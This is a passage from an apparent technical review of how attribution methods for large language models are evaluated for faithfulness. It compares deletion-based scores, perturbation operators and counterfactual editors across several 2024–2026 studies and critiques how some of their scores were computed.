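Sun and colleagues published their study of highlighted words in October 2025. Two months later, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) tested explanations of answers that take several steps of reasoning. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) each introduced new attribution methods and compared them with existing ones.

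| Study | Output measured | What the tester removes | Replacement | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Log-probability of the model's answer | 1 to 5 tokens, or 1% to 5% of a long text | A mask of unspecified type | Higher |
| Walker and Ewetz | Probability of the original output | Prompt sentences, one after another | End-of-sequence tokens | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Log-probability of the correct next token | 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens | Zero embeddings; padding tokens in a second test | More negative |
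| Shilpika and colleagues | Log-probability of the whole response | Top-ranked tokens, step by step | Other tokens | Higher |

A reader can compare two attribution methods that one study tested on the same model and data, but not scores from different studies. Even the two studies that measure the log-probability of a short output use different scales. Liu and colleagues find the area between the cut-offs with the trapezoidal rule:

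AOPC = ½ × 0.05 × [d(5%) + d(10%)] + ½ × 0.10 × [d(10%) + d(20%)]

Here each d is the change in log-probability, which is negative if the word becomes less likely. The formula gives the 10% cut-off half of the total weight. It doesn't divide by the width of the interval, 0.15, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as averages. If they followed the formula, a score of −1.32 means an average change of −8.8, which makes the correct word about 6,600 times less probable. If they divided by the width, the same score means the word becomes under four times less probable.

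The scores of Sun and colleagues are harder to explain. By their formula, an average drop of 849 for attention weights on long texts would make the answer more than 10^368 times less probable, which is implausible for a short answer. The scores also grow with text length. When a second passage doubled the average length, the score for feature ablation (their name for leave-one-out) rose from 843.7 to 1,690.2. Perhaps they summed log-probabilities over the whole text instead of only the answer. If so, attention's high comprehensiveness on Qwen2.5-7B is weaker evidence against deletion scores than it appears.

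Shilpika and colleagues call their deletion score NAOPC but describe it as the average drop across the steps. They don't mention rescaling by the lowest and highest attainable values, so their scores may be ordinary AOPC and unsuitable for comparing models.

Both log-probability studies include a 5% cut-off for long texts. If they had published the probabilities before and after that step, readers could have compared the drops on one scale, though the models, tasks and replacements would still differ.

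### Operators that the methods and tests share

Of the four, only Liu and colleagues report a second perturbation operator. Their three methods, called Scopes, each measure how strongly a tiny change in each token's embedding would affect a different property of the output. Semantic Scope uses the score of the correct next word, Fisher Scope uses the direction in which the whole set of next-token probabilities is most sensitive, and Temperature Scope uses the model's confidence.

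They tested six models with up to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The models must predict the last word of a story in one dataset and the last word of an English translation from German in the other. With zero embeddings, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the best Scope on the same passages as in the significance test, which slightly favours it.

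Fisher and Temperature Scope do not use the correct word, yet they often did better than methods designed to explain that word's score. It is therefore hard to attribute their success to similarity between the methods and the test.

The clear exception was Gemma-3 4B on translations, where the operator changed the order of the methods.

| Method | Zero embeddings | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 |
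| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Input times gradient | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Random | −0.18 | −0.14 |

Temperature Scope went from last to first among the methods other than random selection. Integrated gradients led in the first test, which used the same all-zero embeddings as the method's baseline, but lost its lead in the second. Sharing an operator with the test did not guarantee a good score, since on LLaMA-3.2 3B integrated gradients did worse than every other method except random selection under both operators.

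Liu and colleagues avoided tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text because these can attract attention regardless of the rest of the text. But they could not avoid the end-of-text token with Qwen, which also uses it for padding. Walker and Ewetz used end-of-sequence tokens throughout.

Walker and Ewetz's CAGE method starts from any existing attribution method and also traces influence through the text the model has already written. Suppose half of an answer's attribution goes to an intermediate sentence, which depends entirely on the first sentence of the prompt. CAGE passes that half on to the prompt sentence, while the usual approach discards it. Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It improved both of their deletion scores in all 120 comparisons, although some gains were as small as 0.001.

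Two of the five attribution methods replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as the test does, and integrated gradients uses the same token as its baseline. This could distort the ranking of the five methods. It is less of a problem when comparing CAGE with the usual approach, because both start from the same attributions.

Shilpika and colleagues' method is a form of marginalising that measures the effect on the probability of the whole response. Both the method and their test of it replace tokens, though not necessarily with the same replacements. They compared the method with five others on six models and report that it was usually better or close. This is weak evidence that the method is more faithful, because the comparison used only seven prompts and one operator.

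Sun and colleagues don't say which token their test uses as a mask. If it is the padding token, the test shares an operator with two of their methods, feature ablation and integrated gradients, which both use that token.

### Do natural replacements give more reliable rankings?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, directly tested how perturbation operators affect a generative model. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one trained to follow instructions in general. Both classified texts by predicting a label as the next word.

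Their alternative to deletion uses a second language model as an editor:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the foil, the label the classifier ranked second.
3. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A better explanation should need fewer masked tokens, so the number needed can replace the switching point. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the altered texts were out-of-distribution for Gemma. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the percentage of such texts among the altered film-review sentences, as a range over three attribution methods.

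| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, Pythia 1.4B | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Editor, Pythia 2.8B | 0.4–0.9 | 1.3–2.6 |
| Editor, GPT-J | 0.7–2.0 | 6.4–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Hiding from attention | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

For the instruction-following model, nearly every text with mask or unknown-word tokens was out of distribution. The results for deletion varied by attribution method, which matters even more for comparing methods. Deleting the words chosen by gradient length produced an unnatural text 20% of the time, compared with 81% for Kernel SHAP, so the damage affects the two methods unequally when a tester compares them.

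The low percentages for the fine-tuned model offer limited reassurance, because the check may no longer detect unnatural text. A text full of mask tokens is no more natural after fine-tuning, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to such changes.

They also compared how each replacement ranked the attribution methods. For the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements gave similar rankings. For the instruction-following model, only the three editors agreed well with one another. This suggests that deletion scores are less dependable for general-purpose models, but the editors could also agree because they all write new evidence for the foil. The other four replacements add no such evidence and may often fail to change the prediction by the 50% limit, which would leave ties between methods and lower agreement.

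The limit also narrows the range of the editors' scores, because texts whose prediction never changed count as 50%. For the instruction-following model on film-review sentences, the averages ranged from 40.3% to 45.4%, with random selection at 44.3% to 44.8%. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection. The experiment covers only classification, so it doesn't show whether an editor would work for free-form answers.

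### Comparisons with known evidence

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the five highest attribution scores in a passage could predict whether a model had answered from the passage or from its memory. When the two conflicted, feature ablation scores typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source, and integrated gradients scores only about 9%. Yet the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients was within 4% of feature ablation's on both models and both datasets with published single-passage scores. Comprehensiveness therefore barely reflected a difference that mattered for this use, although the doubts about how the scores were calculated apply here too.

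Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured *coverage*, the share of the original sentences that received an appropriate amount of attribution. The table compares coverage with the area under the deletion curve for five attribution methods, all combined with CAGE.

| Attribution method | Coverage, Llama 3B | Deletion area, Llama 3B | Coverage, Llama 8B | Deletion area, Llama 8B |
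|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.412 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.621 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 0.409 |
| Context length probing | 0.483 | 0.208 | 0.502 | 0.222 |
| ReAGent | 0.437 | 0.204 | 0.472 | 0.218 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.420 | 0.213 | 0.437 | 0.221 |

Higher coverage and a lower area are better. On the 8B model, both measures favour the three methods that replace parts of the prompt. On the 3B model, these methods still have the lowest areas but the worst coverage. Using the same replacement as the test can't fully explain their low areas, because ReAGent had the lowest area on both models and it fills gaps with likely words, while the test uses end-of-sequence tokens.

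Coverage is also biased, because it counts a sentence only if that sentence's share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal share. If three sentences matter but one matters most, an accurate explanation might give them shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and its coverage would be only two thirds.
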